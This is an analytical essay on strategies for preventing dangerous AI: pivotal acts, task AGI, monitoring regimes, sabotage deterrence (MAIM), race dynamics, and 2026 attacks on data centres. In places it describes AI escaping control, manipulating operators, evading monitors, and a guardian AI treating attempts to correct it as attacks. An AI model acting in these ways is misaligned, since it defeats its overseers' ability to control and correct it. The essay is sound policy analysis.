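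The state would use its lead to make other countries submit, perhaps without a war, and to set up an "AI police" that monitored every place where someone could build a dangerous AI. It would either ban advanced AI or develop it slowly by a safer path. Turchin gives no date for the end of this arrangement.

A government can make little use of an advantage it doesn't know it has. In 1947 the Soviet Union hinted that the atomic bomb was no longer a secret, which left outsiders unsure how far Soviet work had progressed. Turchin therefore wants the intelligence service to achieve dominance in information first. He argues that Allied code-breakers in the Second World War could tell they were ahead, because Germany would have adopted stronger codes if it had been equally good at breaking them. This inference is shaky because Germany strengthened its naval Enigma in 1942 while it was reading British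 convoy signals.

Turchin doesn't recommend his own plan. He says it would mean starting a war against the whole world without an overwhelming advantage, but thinks it might be the only chance to stop a hostile superintelligence. Most of the advantages he lists would be "major" in Sotala's sense rather than decisive, and he concedes that a decisive one might last no more than a year.

A year is very little time for this job. If the AI police had to cover a million sites within a year, the winner would have to equip more than 2,700 sites a day, many in countries it had just defeated or threatened. The United States got no nuclear inspectors into the Soviet Union during its four-year nuclear monopoly.

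### Yudkowsky's pivotal act

Eliezer Yudkowsky proposes using a powerful AI for one enormous task. The entry *Pivotal act* in Arbital, an online reference work on AI safety that he helped found, defines a pivotal act as one that will make a large positive difference a billion years later. In practice, the term usually means an action that ends the danger from other AI projects. Curing cancer would not count, because those projects would continue.

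For example, scanning the brains of fifty researchers and running the copies at 10,000 times normal speed would count. In one week, each copy would have about 190 years of subjective time to work out how to make AI safe. Arbital treats a world government that monitors dangerous technologies as only a borderline case, though Turchin's plan is meant to produce roughly that.

The limited AI would be a "task AGI", which Arbital's *Task-directed AGI* describes as an AI that follows people's orders and can complete each one with limited effort and resources. It can ask its operators what they mean, and it needs no more intelligence than the task requires. One variety would know a great deal about physics and engineering but have little or no ability to model human minds, which should make it worse at manipulating its operators. *Task-directed AGI* suggests that aiming for a task AGI rather than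 an independent ruler might reduce the problem from "impossibly difficult" to "insanely difficult".

In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky (2022) gives "burn all GPUs" as his usual example of a pivotal act. GPUs are the chips that developers use to train and run most advanced AI. He says he doesn't advocate burning them, and uses the example as a slight overestimate of how powerful the AI would have to be. He expects that two years after the leading project can destroy the world, five others will be able to too, so one safe project would have little time to act.

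Yudkowsky would accept an AI that carried out a pivotal act if it had a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. Accepting that much risk makes sense only to someone who thinks extinction is nearly certain otherwise. His 50% threshold is close to the 55% limit for a guardian that prevents forty projects.

In principle, the arrangement ends when the AI finishes its task. But new chip factories take a few years to build, so burning every GPU once would delay dangerous AI by only a few years unless something else changed. If the AI had to keep destroying the replacements, its operators would be running an ongoing nanny rather than an AI that stops after one task.

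### Strong enough to stop everyone, weak enough to trust

Arbital's central question about limited AI is which pivotal act an AI could perform while being much safer to build than an AI that could do anything. Yudkowsky argues that no such act exists. If a system weak enough to be harmless could stop every other AI project, he reasons, people could probably already do so themselves. They can't, so they would need an AI that can solve problems they are nowhere near solving.

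He adds that such abilities extend beyond the intended task. Nobody can build a system that can drive red cars but not blue ones, and an AI that could find and destroy chips in every country would be able to do many other things to those countries. Its makers also couldn't practise, because everyone would be on guard after the first failed attempt to burn the world's GPUs.

The first step of this argument overlooks that people sometimes fail to do something because there are too few of them, even though they are intelligent enough to do it. East Germany's secret police had about 90,000 full-time staff to watch 16 million people, and few countries could afford that. A million AIs, each no cleverer than a competent inspector, could read every electricity bill and chip delivery record in the world. This would be a new power that doesn't require superhuman intelligence.

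But the operator would first have to obtain the records. Governments might hand them over, but then much of the political problem would already be solved. Otherwise, the operator would have to steal them or take them by force. Limited AI therefore looks much less suited to conquering the world than to policing one that has already been conquered or has agreed to inspections.

Turchin hoped to avoid the dilemma because in 2018 narrow AI was advancing and general AI was lagging behind, but that has changed. The OpenAI models that broke into the UK AI Security Institute's hardest test network are general-purpose systems, and the skills that make a model good at hacking also help it do AI research. An intelligence service that wanted the best system for cyberattack would now probably start with a general model and try to restrict it. One commenter on the EA Forum suggests removing abilities by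 leaving computer code out of the training data, which might make a model safer but would also make it useless for cyberattack.

Another way to restrict an AI is to make it ask for instructions. In a discussion published with Arbital's entry on task AGI, Paul Christiano objects that this soon becomes impractical, because people would have to help make every medium- or long-term decision. He would let the AI predict what its operators would say and consult them only occasionally. Yudkowsky thinks an AI that tries to do a job with few side effects, and reports any large ones it expects, would be easier to get right than one that predicts everything people would object to. Christiano's objection is more serious for an AI that guards the whole world, because it would face far too many decisions to refer them all to people.

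Barnett and Scher (2025) take up the same problem in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded. They ask what level of intelligence a decisive strategic advantage requires and how a project could keep that level low. They suggest that aiming for one specific capability might be much safer than building a superintelligence and then working out how to use it. Their candidates include cyberattack, mass persuasion, and AI workers that are no better than human workers but could give their owner a large economic lead.

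Whether a limited AI could secure the advantage remains an open question, and none of the three candidate routes, cyberattack, economic lead and persuasion, looks sufficient. A cyberattack would have to disable a whole nuclear command system at once. An economic lead would take years to build and might still leave a rival with its missiles. Persuasion is harder to assess because nobody has shown how effective it can be, but a government that controls its own media and censors the internet could block much of it.

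### Watching a million sites

Suppose somebody overcomes all this and sets up a system to monitor a million sites, such as data centres, universities and offices, ten of which contain dangerous AI projects. The system has a 99% chance of detecting each project, and it wrongly flags 0.1% of the harmless sites. It will raise about 1,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in a hundred will be correct. There is also about a 10% chance that it will miss at least one of the ten projects.

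A second monitor with the same error rates could greatly reduce one kind of mistake but would make the other more common. The table is for two monitors that make their mistakes independently.

| Arrangement | False accusations | Chance of missing at least one project |
|---|---|---|
| One monitor | 1,000 | 10% |
| Two monitors, act only if both raise the alarm | 1 | 18% |
| Two monitors, act if either raises the alarm | 2,000 | 0.1% |

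Which option is best depends on what happens after an alarm. 2,000 false alarms are a nuisance if inspectors visit the site, but a disaster if the system automatically destroys the site's computers, especially if some are in hospitals or belong to a nuclear power. The 0.1% in the bottom row is optimistic, because a project that has learned to hide from one monitor will probably be good at hiding from the other.

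The chance that a monitor misses at least one dangerous project grows over time. If ten such projects start every year and a single monitor has a 99% chance of catching each one, it has a 37% chance of catching them all for a decade and practically no chance of doing so for Goertzel's 200 years. To have a 90% chance of catching all 2,000 projects, it would have to miss no more than about one in 19,000 on average.

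But catching every project may not be necessary. If there are 2,000 unsafe projects over the 200 years, and each missed one has a 2% chance of causing a catastrophe, a monitor that catches 99% of them gives humanity a 67% chance of surviving. Without a monitor, humanity would have almost no chance. An imperfect monitor could therefore be well worth having if the danger per project is modest, but it would be nearly useless if, as Yudkowsky believes, almost any unsafe project that gets far enough will kill everyone.

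### Critch's case against planning a pivotal act

The AI researcher Andrew Critch thinks that intending to carry out a pivotal act does harm even if nobody attempts one. In *“Pivotal Act” Intentions*, Critch (2022) considers a company that plans to shut down all its competitors by force. It might hack their computers, send tiny robots to destroy their chips, or threaten them until they give up.

Employees change jobs, so the competitors would find out. They would fear for their property and perhaps for their lives, and would take more risks to get powerful AI first. The company would also have to hire people willing to act against the rest of the world. Critch expects such people to be bad at working with outsiders and, as the company grew, to stop trusting one another. If they got the technology, they would feel pressure to use it before anyone could stop them.

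Critch also disputes the reasoning behind the plan. Its supporters say that unsafe AGI could kill everyone, and that somebody will eventually build it if the first group to build safe AGI lets other projects continue. They conclude that the first group should use its AI to destroy everyone else's hardware. Critch largely accepts the premises but not the conclusion, because the group doesn't have to act alone. It will probably develop other surprising abilities before it reaches AGI, and it can demonstrate them to influential people who had not believed they were possible. Those people could then help to regulate AI.

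Critch wants humanity to be able to destroy hardware in an emergency, for example with non-nuclear electromagnetic pulse devices, but he doesn't think AI companies should build them. Two months later, in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, he proposed that many states and companies could each build part of an "AI immune system", including a far more secure internet and a network of pulse emitters to shut down rogue AIs.

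Yudkowsky asked in reply who would run the emitters, how those people would monitor every computer in the world, and what violence they would use on countries that refused to take part. He said he had chosen "burn all GPUs" to be frank about how frightening these plans are, and that vague plans only sound less frightening. This is a strong objection to the immune system, which would need something close to a world government. It is a weaker objection to Critch's point about intentions, because companies have less reason to fear a system that their own governments are openly negotiating than a competitor's secret plan to attack them.

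Others think Critch is too hopeful about governments. One EA Forum commenter says that people who favour a pivotal act mostly expect that they couldn't persuade institutions such as the United Nations, and that "Humanity should do X" is not a plan. Another critic expects careful AI projects to be much slower than careless ones. This critic worries that extra steps and committees would delay careful projects further in building and deploying AGI, leaving them less time to make it safe.

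The most useful reply is that technical and political ability can partly substitute for each other. A group with no political support needs an AI strong enough to overpower everyone, while a group with the support of most governments might need only good monitoring software. Each government that a project wins over therefore lets it use a less intelligent AI, which is easier to make safe. So even a supporter of pivotal acts has a reason to try Critch's approach first.

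Some of the disagreement is about whether safety comes in sudden jumps. Arbital would not call an event pivotal if it raised the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 51%, but twenty such events could raise it to 70%. A comment on the LessWrong post *pivotal acts means something specific* recommends dropping the term because it encourages people to think up heroic actions, and people seldom make complex systems safer that way. That is good advice if there is time for twenty small improvements, but there probably isn't if the second project is six months from destroying the world.

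At least one recent case went roughly as Critch hoped. AI companies told the US government about weaknesses they had found in encryption, and the government urged people to switch. But new encryption is fairly cheap and makes its users safer, while shutting down AI projects would cost governments and companies far more.

### Abuse, surveillance and the need for upgrades

Someone who can order an AI to shut down dangerous laboratories can also order it to shut down a newspaper. Arbital calls the temptation to misuse a task AGI in this way a "moral hazard" and notes that it lasts as long as people use the system. With an AI that rules independently, the temptation arises mostly during development, while the programmers can still choose its goals.

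Turchin worries that leaders of corrupt governments would use the system to enrich themselves. He also thinks that most people who tried to take over the world with narrow AI would have nationalist or sectarian aims and might never work on making AI safe.

Barnett and Scher see a major risk of authoritarian control in any scheme that centralises computing power, and they mention rules requiring several parties to act together as a possible safeguard. Suppose five bodies supervise the guardian and any three can give it an order. If each has an independent 10% chance of becoming corrupt, the chance that at least three do is about 0.9%. But the bodies would be unlikely to be independent if one country had conquered the others and appointed all five.

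The surveillance might also be very hard to end. Two hundred years is about seven generations, so most people under Goertzel's AI nanny would never have known anything else. People trying to switch it off early would look much like the people it was built to stop, so a mistaken nanny might treat the attempt to correct it as an attack.

A guardian that stayed the same would slowly become less effective, because better algorithms let people build equally capable AIs with fewer chips. If the number needed for a dangerous project halved every year, a project that first took 100,000 chips would take about 100 after ten years. Inspectors who could at first focus on a few hundred large data centres would then have to search ordinary offices. Goertzel's nanny could prevent this only by also policing research into algorithms, which might mean watching what mathematicians write on their own computers.

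A commenter on Critch's second essay argues that a crude detector would shut down nearly every computer if it acted on weak evidence, and would miss dangerous AIs if it required strong evidence. The commenter adds that a precise detector that is never updated would have to correctly identify future AIs that its designers have never seen. If its operators kept updating it, anyone who corrupted an update could take over the whole system.

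The operators would be under strong pressure to update the limited AI, because missing one dangerous project might be fatal. They would then be doing the advanced AI research they had forbidden to everyone else, and no competitor or foreign inspector could check their work. Each major upgrade would be another risky project of the kind Dewey counted. With one upgrade a year and a 2% risk each time, the chance of getting through fifty years would again be 36%.

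### What the proponents want now

By 2025 MIRI was recommending a different approach. Barnett and Scher discuss an American national project that would race to build advanced AI, gain a decisive strategic advantage and use it to control AI development everywhere. They consider the project very dangerous and unlikely to succeed, with a high risk of losing control of the AI, starting a war or locking in a bad government. They warn that even if the AI worked, the steps needed to secure the world might be technically impossible or too invasive for people to accept.

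They would rather see governments agree to halt frontier AI development. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, also called for an international ban in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Neither work relies on a task AGI to save the world, because both argue that nobody knows how to make such a powerful system safe. Goertzel took a different approach, co-founding SingularityNET in 2017 to develop AI that no single company or government would control.

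MIRI's plan would still allow limited AI. Barnett and Scher would permit narrow systems for work such as biology and medicine during a halt, and more kinds of AI as people came to understand them better. They think the halt might have to last decades or even centuries. Its inspectors would face the same false alarms and shrinking data centres as Turchin's AI police, but they would have the consent of the countries they inspected.

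## Would rivals attack before the leader could win?

A country pursuing a decisive strategic advantage has to survive until it gets one. If its rivals can see what it is trying to do, they have a reason to stop it while they still can. The American officers who wanted to strike the Soviet Union before it had a bomb reasoned this way. According to *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025), the United States also seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. It held back both times, and China tested its first bomb in 1964.

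### When does sabotage make sense?

Suppose a rival thinks the leader's project has a 30% chance of producing a decisive advantage, and that the rival would lose 100 units of value if it did. The rival's expected loss is 30 units. If it can reliably stop the project by sabotage and lose only 20 units by doing so, sabotage is the better choice. The same is true whenever the rival puts the chance of a decisive advantage above 20%.

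Small changes to the example can reverse the result.

| Situation | Expected loss if the rival does nothing | Expected loss if it tries sabotage | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 30 | 20 | Sabotage |
| The project has only a 10% chance of success | 10 | 20 | Do nothing |
| Sabotage fails 40% of the time | 30 | 32 | Do nothing |
| There is a 15% chance of retaliation costing 100 | 30 | 35 | Do nothing |
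| Same risk of retaliation, but the project has a 60% chance of success | 60 | 35 | Sabotage |

Rivals may hold off attacking the leader's project because they are unsure how far it has progressed or because they fear retaliation. Both reasons become weaker once the leader is visibly close to winning.

The rival might also wait for better information. Suppose that in a year it will know for certain whether the project will succeed, and that sabotage will still work and involve the same loss of 20. It would then sabotage the project only in the 30% of cases where it has to, for an expected loss of 6. But the project may already be unstoppable by then. If the chance of that is *q*, the expected loss from waiting is 6 + 24*q*, which is less than 20 unless *q* is above 58%. So even a frightened government should usually wait, unless it expects the last stage of the leader's progress to be too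 fast to interrupt.

Sabotage may also only delay the leader. Around 2010 the computer worm Stuxnet, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand Iranian centrifuges, but Iran soon replaced them. If the rival in the example has to repeat its sabotage every year, losing 20 each time, by the second year it will have lost more than the 30 it feared losing. Delay is worthwhile mainly if the rival can use the time to catch up or negotiate.

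### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI when they wrote their paper. They argue that the threat of sabotage already limits what any country can do with AI. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age.

A country that builds a superintelligence endangers everyone if it loses control of it, and gains power over its rivals if it doesn't. Its rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project, whichever outcome each of them thinks is more likely. Hendrycks and colleagues say MAIM describes the existing situation. They think AI projects are so easy to spy on and damage that no treaty is needed, as long as governments recognise the position they are in.

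A rival could respond with increasing force:

1. spying on the project;
2. covert sabotage, which slows the project without revealing who did it;
3. open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supplies;
4. physical attacks on the same targets;
5. wider hostilities, including threats to things that have nothing to do with AI.

Hendrycks and colleagues expect physical attacks would probably be unnecessary, but they accept that the arrangement would need maintenance. Each side has to know what the other is prepared to do, and AI chips have to be kept from extremists who might not respond to threats. They say governments should build large data centres far from cities and be able to tell a data centre used in a bid for dominance from one that only runs consumer services. They also say governments should agree not to fortify their projects, much as the superpowers agreed in 1972 to limit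 missile defences so that both would stay vulnerable.

There is little evidence that MAIM already restrains anyone. American companies openly aim to automate AI research, and there is no publicly known case of China or Russia sabotaging one of them to prevent it. Covert sabotage can look like an ordinary fault, so the lack of known cases doesn't prove much. But if deterrence were working, the leader should be holding back, and the METR assessment found Anthropic speeding up.

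Nuclear deterrence is also an imperfect comparison because a country that starts a nuclear war may lose its cities, whereas a country whose AI project is sabotaged loses some chips and some time. If, for example, winning has a value of 100 and being sabotaged has a value of −10, a country can expect to gain from trying whenever its chance of getting through is above about 9%. Sabotage would then have to work more than nine times in ten to deter the attempt, unless the rival threatened some further punishment. The last step on the list provides such a punishment, but it also makes a wider war more likely.

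### Where MAIM could break down

*Unclear red lines.* Hendrycks and colleagues say that a state can expect sabotage if any rival considers its project an unacceptable risk, so the most frightened rival decides whether there is an attack. If three rivals each have an independent 20% chance of deciding to attack, the chance that at least one does is 49%. The clearest danger sign in the paper is an "intelligence recursion", in which AIs carry out AI research without people, but companies are approaching that point gradually. Even with access to Anthropic's internal data, METR could estimate only within a wide range how much AI was speeding up AI research. A foreign intelligence service would usually have less information.

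Hendrycks and colleagues respond that rivals can use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. AI inspectors might one day read a project's code on site and report whether it broke the rules without revealing its secrets, though they call this speculative. They also want governments to explain in advance how they would probably respond, which would help a victim interpret an attack but not predict which project would provoke one.

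*Hidden or dispersed projects.* The leader could bury its data centres or spread the work over many sites. The paper replies that building underground takes three to five times as long and would raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Cooling would be difficult, expansion harder still, and the project would remain exposed to hackers and disloyal staff. The argument is good on time but weaker on money, since Amazon alone has committed $220 billion to capital spending in 2026, according to Haranas (2026), in *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*. The United Arab Emirates is now considering underground data centres, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. For dispersed projects, the paper relies mainly on the same future inspections.

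An attack on a data centre could escalate because the victim might not know whether it was over or was the start of a war. Hendrycks and colleagues want states to develop better cyberattacks so that they never need missiles, and to keep data centres away from cities so that fewer people die if missiles are used. These measures would limit the damage from the first attack, but they would not stop a nuclear power from retaliating if it believed the attack had taken away its best chance of security.

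*Speed.* The paper describes a scenario in which 10,000 copies of an AI researcher each work 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this made overall progress only ten times faster, a decade of AI development would fit into a year. A rival that took three months to notice, decide and act would then let the leader make thirty months' worth of progress. Hendrycks and colleagues expect rivals to intervene before a project nears completion, which avoids this problem but means attacking when the evidence is weakest. In the example above, a fast final stage also makes it rational to stop waiting. A government that trusted this reasoning would sometimes attack projects that were never going to succeed.

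### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that the danger of attack is a reason not to race at all. For the sake of argument, they assume, as supporters of a race do, that superintelligence would give its first developer a decisive military advantage and that governments are well informed, rational and concerned above all with survival. They then ask what such governments would do about an American project.

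In their view, the United States could avoid a serious risk of war in only three ways. Its rivals might not understand what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no race to win. The United States might keep the project secret, but the project's energy use, supply chains and researchers would probably give it away. Or its rivals might think they were likely to win, but then the race would be so close that nobody could spare time for safety.

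Good security gives rivals a stronger reason to attack, because they can't keep up by stealing the leader's work. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the players who fell behind regularly turned to direct military conflict.

The same assumptions make an accident worse, because an AI that could defeat every army would be catastrophic if it escaped control. To get that far ahead, it would probably have to improve very quickly, leaving its makers little time to work out how to control it. Even if they did control it, the few people in charge could use it to overpower their own country's institutions.

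Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a trust dilemma, in which each side would rather hold back if the other does, and races only because it fears that the other will race. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would be better off if neither raced. The table gives one side's payoffs in a trust dilemma, using the numbers from their paper.

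| | The other side holds back | The other side races |
|---|---|---|
| **Hold back** | 10 | 0 |
| **Race** | 2 | 1 |

The paper swaps the 0 and the 2. This appears to be a mistake, because with the values as printed, holding back would be best in every case and trust would not matter.

If a government thinks the other side will hold back with probability *q*, its expected payoff is 10*q* from holding back and 2*q* + (1 − *q*) from racing. With these payoffs, holding back is better when *q* is above 1/9, or about 11%, so cooperation needs very little trust.

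The result depends heavily on the 2, which is the value of racing alone.

| Value of racing alone | Trust needed to hold back |
|---|---|
| 2 | 11% |
| 6 | 20% |
| 9 | 50% |
| 9.9 | 91% |
| More than 10 | No amount is enough |

In the last row, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman put a low value on racing alone because they expect it to lead to war, loss of control or tyranny at home. Aschenbrenner would put a high value on it because he expects that a democracy would use its power well if it won. Calling the situation a trust dilemma shows that they disagree about the value of racing alone, but it doesn't settle who is right.

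Katzke and Futerman also give an example in which a rational government would race. In it, the United States thinks building a superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build one, which it considers equally bad. It therefore builds one, since 10% is less than 20%. Adding a 15% risk of a disastrous war would raise the total risk of building to 23.5%, and the United States would hold back. It would also hold back, even with no risk of war, if an agreement cut the chance of a Chinese superintelligence to 5%.

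### What if the advantage is only probable?

The argument is strongest when everyone is certain that superintelligence would be decisive. If they are unsure, there is less to gain from racing, but rivals also have less reason to attack. The incentive to attack weakens faster, because the harm a rival risks by attacking is about the same however likely the project is to succeed, and advanced AI is useful to develop even if it never brings dominance.

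If both sides put the chance of a decisive advantage at 10%, the rival in the original example would leave the project alone, because it would expect to lose 10 by doing so and 20 by sabotaging it. The leader could go on developing AI for medicine, industry and ordinary military purposes, with a small chance of achieving dominance too. Katzke and Futerman's argument about war would not apply. Their argument about control would still have some force, because an AI can cause a catastrophe without being able to defeat every army. But they could no longer show that racing is self-defeating on its supporters' own assumptions.

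If the chance of a decisive advantage is 30% or 60%, the risk of attack returns, so a moderately likely advantage can be enough for Katzke and Futerman's conclusion. The risk depends on the rival's estimate, which may be very different from the leader's. If American officials put the chance at 5% and Chinese officials put it at 40%, the Americans will think they are in an ordinary commercial competition while the Chinese plan sabotage. Public boasting makes this more likely. Katzke and Futerman point to a 2024 essay in which Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wanted democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority". A Chinese planner could reasonably treat that as evidence that the project has a military purpose.

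### Attacks on data centres in 2026

Before 2026 there was little evidence of what happens when one country attacks another's data centres with explosives. Before dawn on 1 March that year, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone damaged a third in Bahrain. According to Asia Times (2026), this was the first time a country had deliberately targeted commercial data centres in wartime. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they attacked Amazon because it supported the American armed forces.

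By August, Iran or the United States had attacked at least five data centres in the Gulf region, according to CNN's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026). One was an Amazon site in Bahrain, which Iran struck again in July. Iran also threatened Stargate, a $30 billion AI data centre in the Emirates, though *AI Sovereignty* (Clancy and Naugle, 2026) reports that Iran had not carried out the threat.

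Some of the damage was permanent. In September, six months after the first strikes, Amazon said it could not recover data stored only in one of its three Emirati zones, and its Bahrain region was still effectively offline. Haranas reports that most customers had restarted elsewhere from backups or from data they could still copy.

In October Ukraine attacked targets more closely connected with AI development. Within a week, its drones struck three of the six Russian data centres belonging to Yandex, a large internet company, and two shut down completely. One of those two reportedly housed two of the company's three supercomputers for training AI (Antoniuk, 2026, *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia*). Yandex said that several modules at the third site were "completely disabled" and that it could not say when its equipment would work again (Meduza,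 2026, *Several modules of Yandex’s data center in Russia completely knocked out*).

These attacks strongly support Hendrycks and colleagues' claim that data centres are easy to damage. Cheap drones disabled buildings full of expensive equipment, and an insurer told CNN that owners can do little to harden such buildings. Russia's nuclear weapons did not protect Yandex from attack.

These cases are much weaker evidence about whether China would attack the United States, or the reverse. Iran and Ukraine were already at war, so hitting another target added little to the retaliation they faced, whereas a superpower at peace would be starting a war. The Modern War Institute notes that most American and Chinese data centres will be inside their own borders, which protects them from all but the most aggressive attacks, though it worries about economies coming to depend on a few dozen enormous sites.

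China would also have to destroy about 86% of American AI computing capacity to reach parity, given the sevenfold American lead. Companies had nearly 3,000 more American data centres planned or under construction in late 2025, according to Axios' *Data centers emerge as targets in warfare's AI era* (2026). Most of these are unsuitable for training the largest models, and a rival that only wanted to interrupt one training run could attack far fewer. But the project could keep copies of its model and methods elsewhere, as Amazon's customers did with their data, and continue on whatever chips survived.

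### How easily could rivals find and stop each kind of project?

A nuclear programme needs specialised plants to produce uranium or plutonium, and other countries can detect a nuclear test from thousands of kilometres away. Governments have still hidden important parts of their programmes. Iran built an enrichment plant inside a mountain at Fordow, which Western leaders revealed in 2009 and the United States bombed in 2025. Attacks can also lead a government to hide its programme. After Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein started a larger secret effort to enrich uranium.

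Rivals can easily find an AI project, but it is hard for them to tell what it is doing. With current methods, a project needs some of the largest data centres in the world, and their construction is visible in satellite images. Those images can't show whether the chips inside are being used to answer customers' questions or to design the next model. The advance that alarms rivals might be a new algorithm running on chips installed years earlier. Katzke and Futerman acknowledge that a project would be harder to spot if developers learned to train a superintelligence across many scattered sites, or with far fewer chips.

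Secrecy can alert rivals to an important project. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. If the leading AI companies "go quiet", as Kokotajlo expects, foreign governments may draw a similar conclusion.

A nanotechnology laboratory would probably be the hardest to find. It would need microscopes, chemists and computers, as thousands of university and company laboratories do, but no rare material that inspectors could track. The closest precedent is the Soviet biological weapons programme, which employed tens of thousands of people, many under cover of civilian research. Western governments badly underestimated it until one of its senior scientists, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989.

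| | Nuclear programme | AI project | Nanotechnology laboratory |
|---|---|---|---|
| What outsiders can see | Reactors, enrichment plants, tests | Large data centres, chip purchases, power use | Very little before mass production |
| What is hardest to discover | Buried or undeclared plants | What the chips are doing | Whether the project exists |
| How easy it is to damage | Easy above ground, hard inside a mountain | Easy above ground, harder if spread over many sites | Easy, once found |
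| What survives an attack | Trained staff and any hidden material | Copies of the model, methods and remaining chips | Designs, and perhaps working machines |
| Likely warning | Usually years | Years for the buildings, perhaps weeks for the breakthrough | Perhaps none until the first assembler works |

Preventive attack is therefore a more serious obstacle to the AI route than to nanotechnology, at least while AI depends on enormous data centres. A rival that discovered an assembler project late would also have to destroy every working assembler, because the machines could copy themselves. If one survived the bombing of the laboratory, even the slow design described earlier would let its owner make everyday-sized objects again in about ten weeks.

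## Who would hold the advantage: a state, a company, a small group or the AI?

Foreign rivals can stop a bid for world domination, and so can the leader's own soldiers, officials or employees, by refusing to take part. When a group of Soviet officials tried to seize power in August 1991, the coup collapsed within three days, largely because troops would not storm the Russian parliament. In December 2024 South Korea's president, Yoon Suk Yeol, declared martial law and sent soldiers to the National Assembly. Many of the soldiers were reluctant to use force, and enough lawmakers got inside to vote against martial law within about three hours.

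Earlier strategic technologies left rulers dependent on soldiers and officials. A president with nuclear weapons still needs bomber crews, police officers and tax collectors. A self-copying factory would replace factory workers, but not the officials who run a country. Advanced AI could do the work of nearly all these people, including the soldiers once it can operate enough robots. Unlike a bomb or a factory, it could also pursue aims that its makers never intended.

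A plot that needs fewer people is also easier to hide. Suppose 500 people know about a plot, and each has a 0.5% chance of warning outsiders in any month. The chance that at least one of them does so in the first month is about 92%. If AI does most of the work and only ten people have to know, the chance is about 5%.

### States

A state is the most obvious candidate to hold a decisive advantage because it has an army and can tax, regulate or take over the companies on its territory. The effect of its victory on everyone else would depend partly on who could still overrule its leaders.

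Elections, courts, legislatures and a free press limit governments, but they depend on people's cooperation. A court can stop a president because officials obey the court, and a legislature can cut off money because the government needs taxes. If AI and robots produced most of a country's wealth, its government could fund itself from a few data centres and factories. Political scientists have long argued that oil revenue similarly helps autocrats by letting them pay their security forces without taxing citizens heavily.

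Some checks would survive at first. Judges could still rule against the government, regional governments might keep their own police, and allies could withhold chips. The company that made the AI could refuse to adapt it for repression. But these checks may be weakest in a crisis, when a bid for domination would probably take place. In April 2026 an American appeals court refused to suspend a Pentagon action against Anthropic while the case continued. The judges would not lightly override the Pentagon's national security judgements during an active military conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

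A lasting advantage would have to be safe with every later leader as well as the one who won it. Suppose a democracy wins, and each new leader has a 5% chance of being someone who would use the advantage to stay in power for good. After ten changes of leader, the chance of having had at least one such leader is about 40%. Aschenbrenner's hope that a democracy would use superintelligence well therefore depends on its institutions remaining strong long after the government stops needing them.

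### Companies

Companies have conquered territory before. In the early nineteenth century the British East India Company had an army of around 200,000 and governed much of India. The British government increased its control over the company from 1773 and took over completely in 1858. It could do this partly because the company's directors, shareholders and legal charter were in London. AI companies are in a similar position, since their leaders and many of their data centres are within reach of their government's police.

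To escape that control, a laboratory would have to keep its lead secret until nobody could stop it. It could probably hide the quality of its best model for a few months, because companies already use models internally before releasing them. Hiding the factories or weapons it needed to fight a country would be much harder. Secrecy is therefore most useful if the advantage comes from cyberattack, or if the laboratory needs only a few days to make its position unbeatable.

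A company might also gain power without defying its government. In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Samuel Martin imagines a dominant AI company that uses its early lead to crush competitors, influence the media and avoid regulation. In this scenario, the government never takes over the company because the company has already changed what voters and politicians want.

A 2026 dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic is the best evidence of what a government and an AI company can make each other do. Anthropic supplied models to American defence agencies on terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon wanted to use them for any lawful purpose. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company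 until 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and exclude it from defence work. He also warned that he might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply its models without the restrictions.

After Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth told military contractors to stop doing any business with the company and designated it a supply chain risk under two laws.

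The courts have reached opposite conclusions about the two designations. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck one down as unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's public criticism of the government, and blocked the wider bans. In September, the appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority found the designation reasonable and worried that "overly constrained AI models" might shut down during a military operation (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse thinks the court probably will (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026).

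Supporters of the designation say that a private supplier should not decide how elected leaders fight a war. In *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues that a vital supplier creates uncertainty in military operations if it reserves control over lawful uses of its technology. Anthropic says AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons and that mass surveillance violates fundamental rights. According to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*, the company argues that the appeals ruling leaves companies open to punishment whenever they refuse a Pentagon demand.

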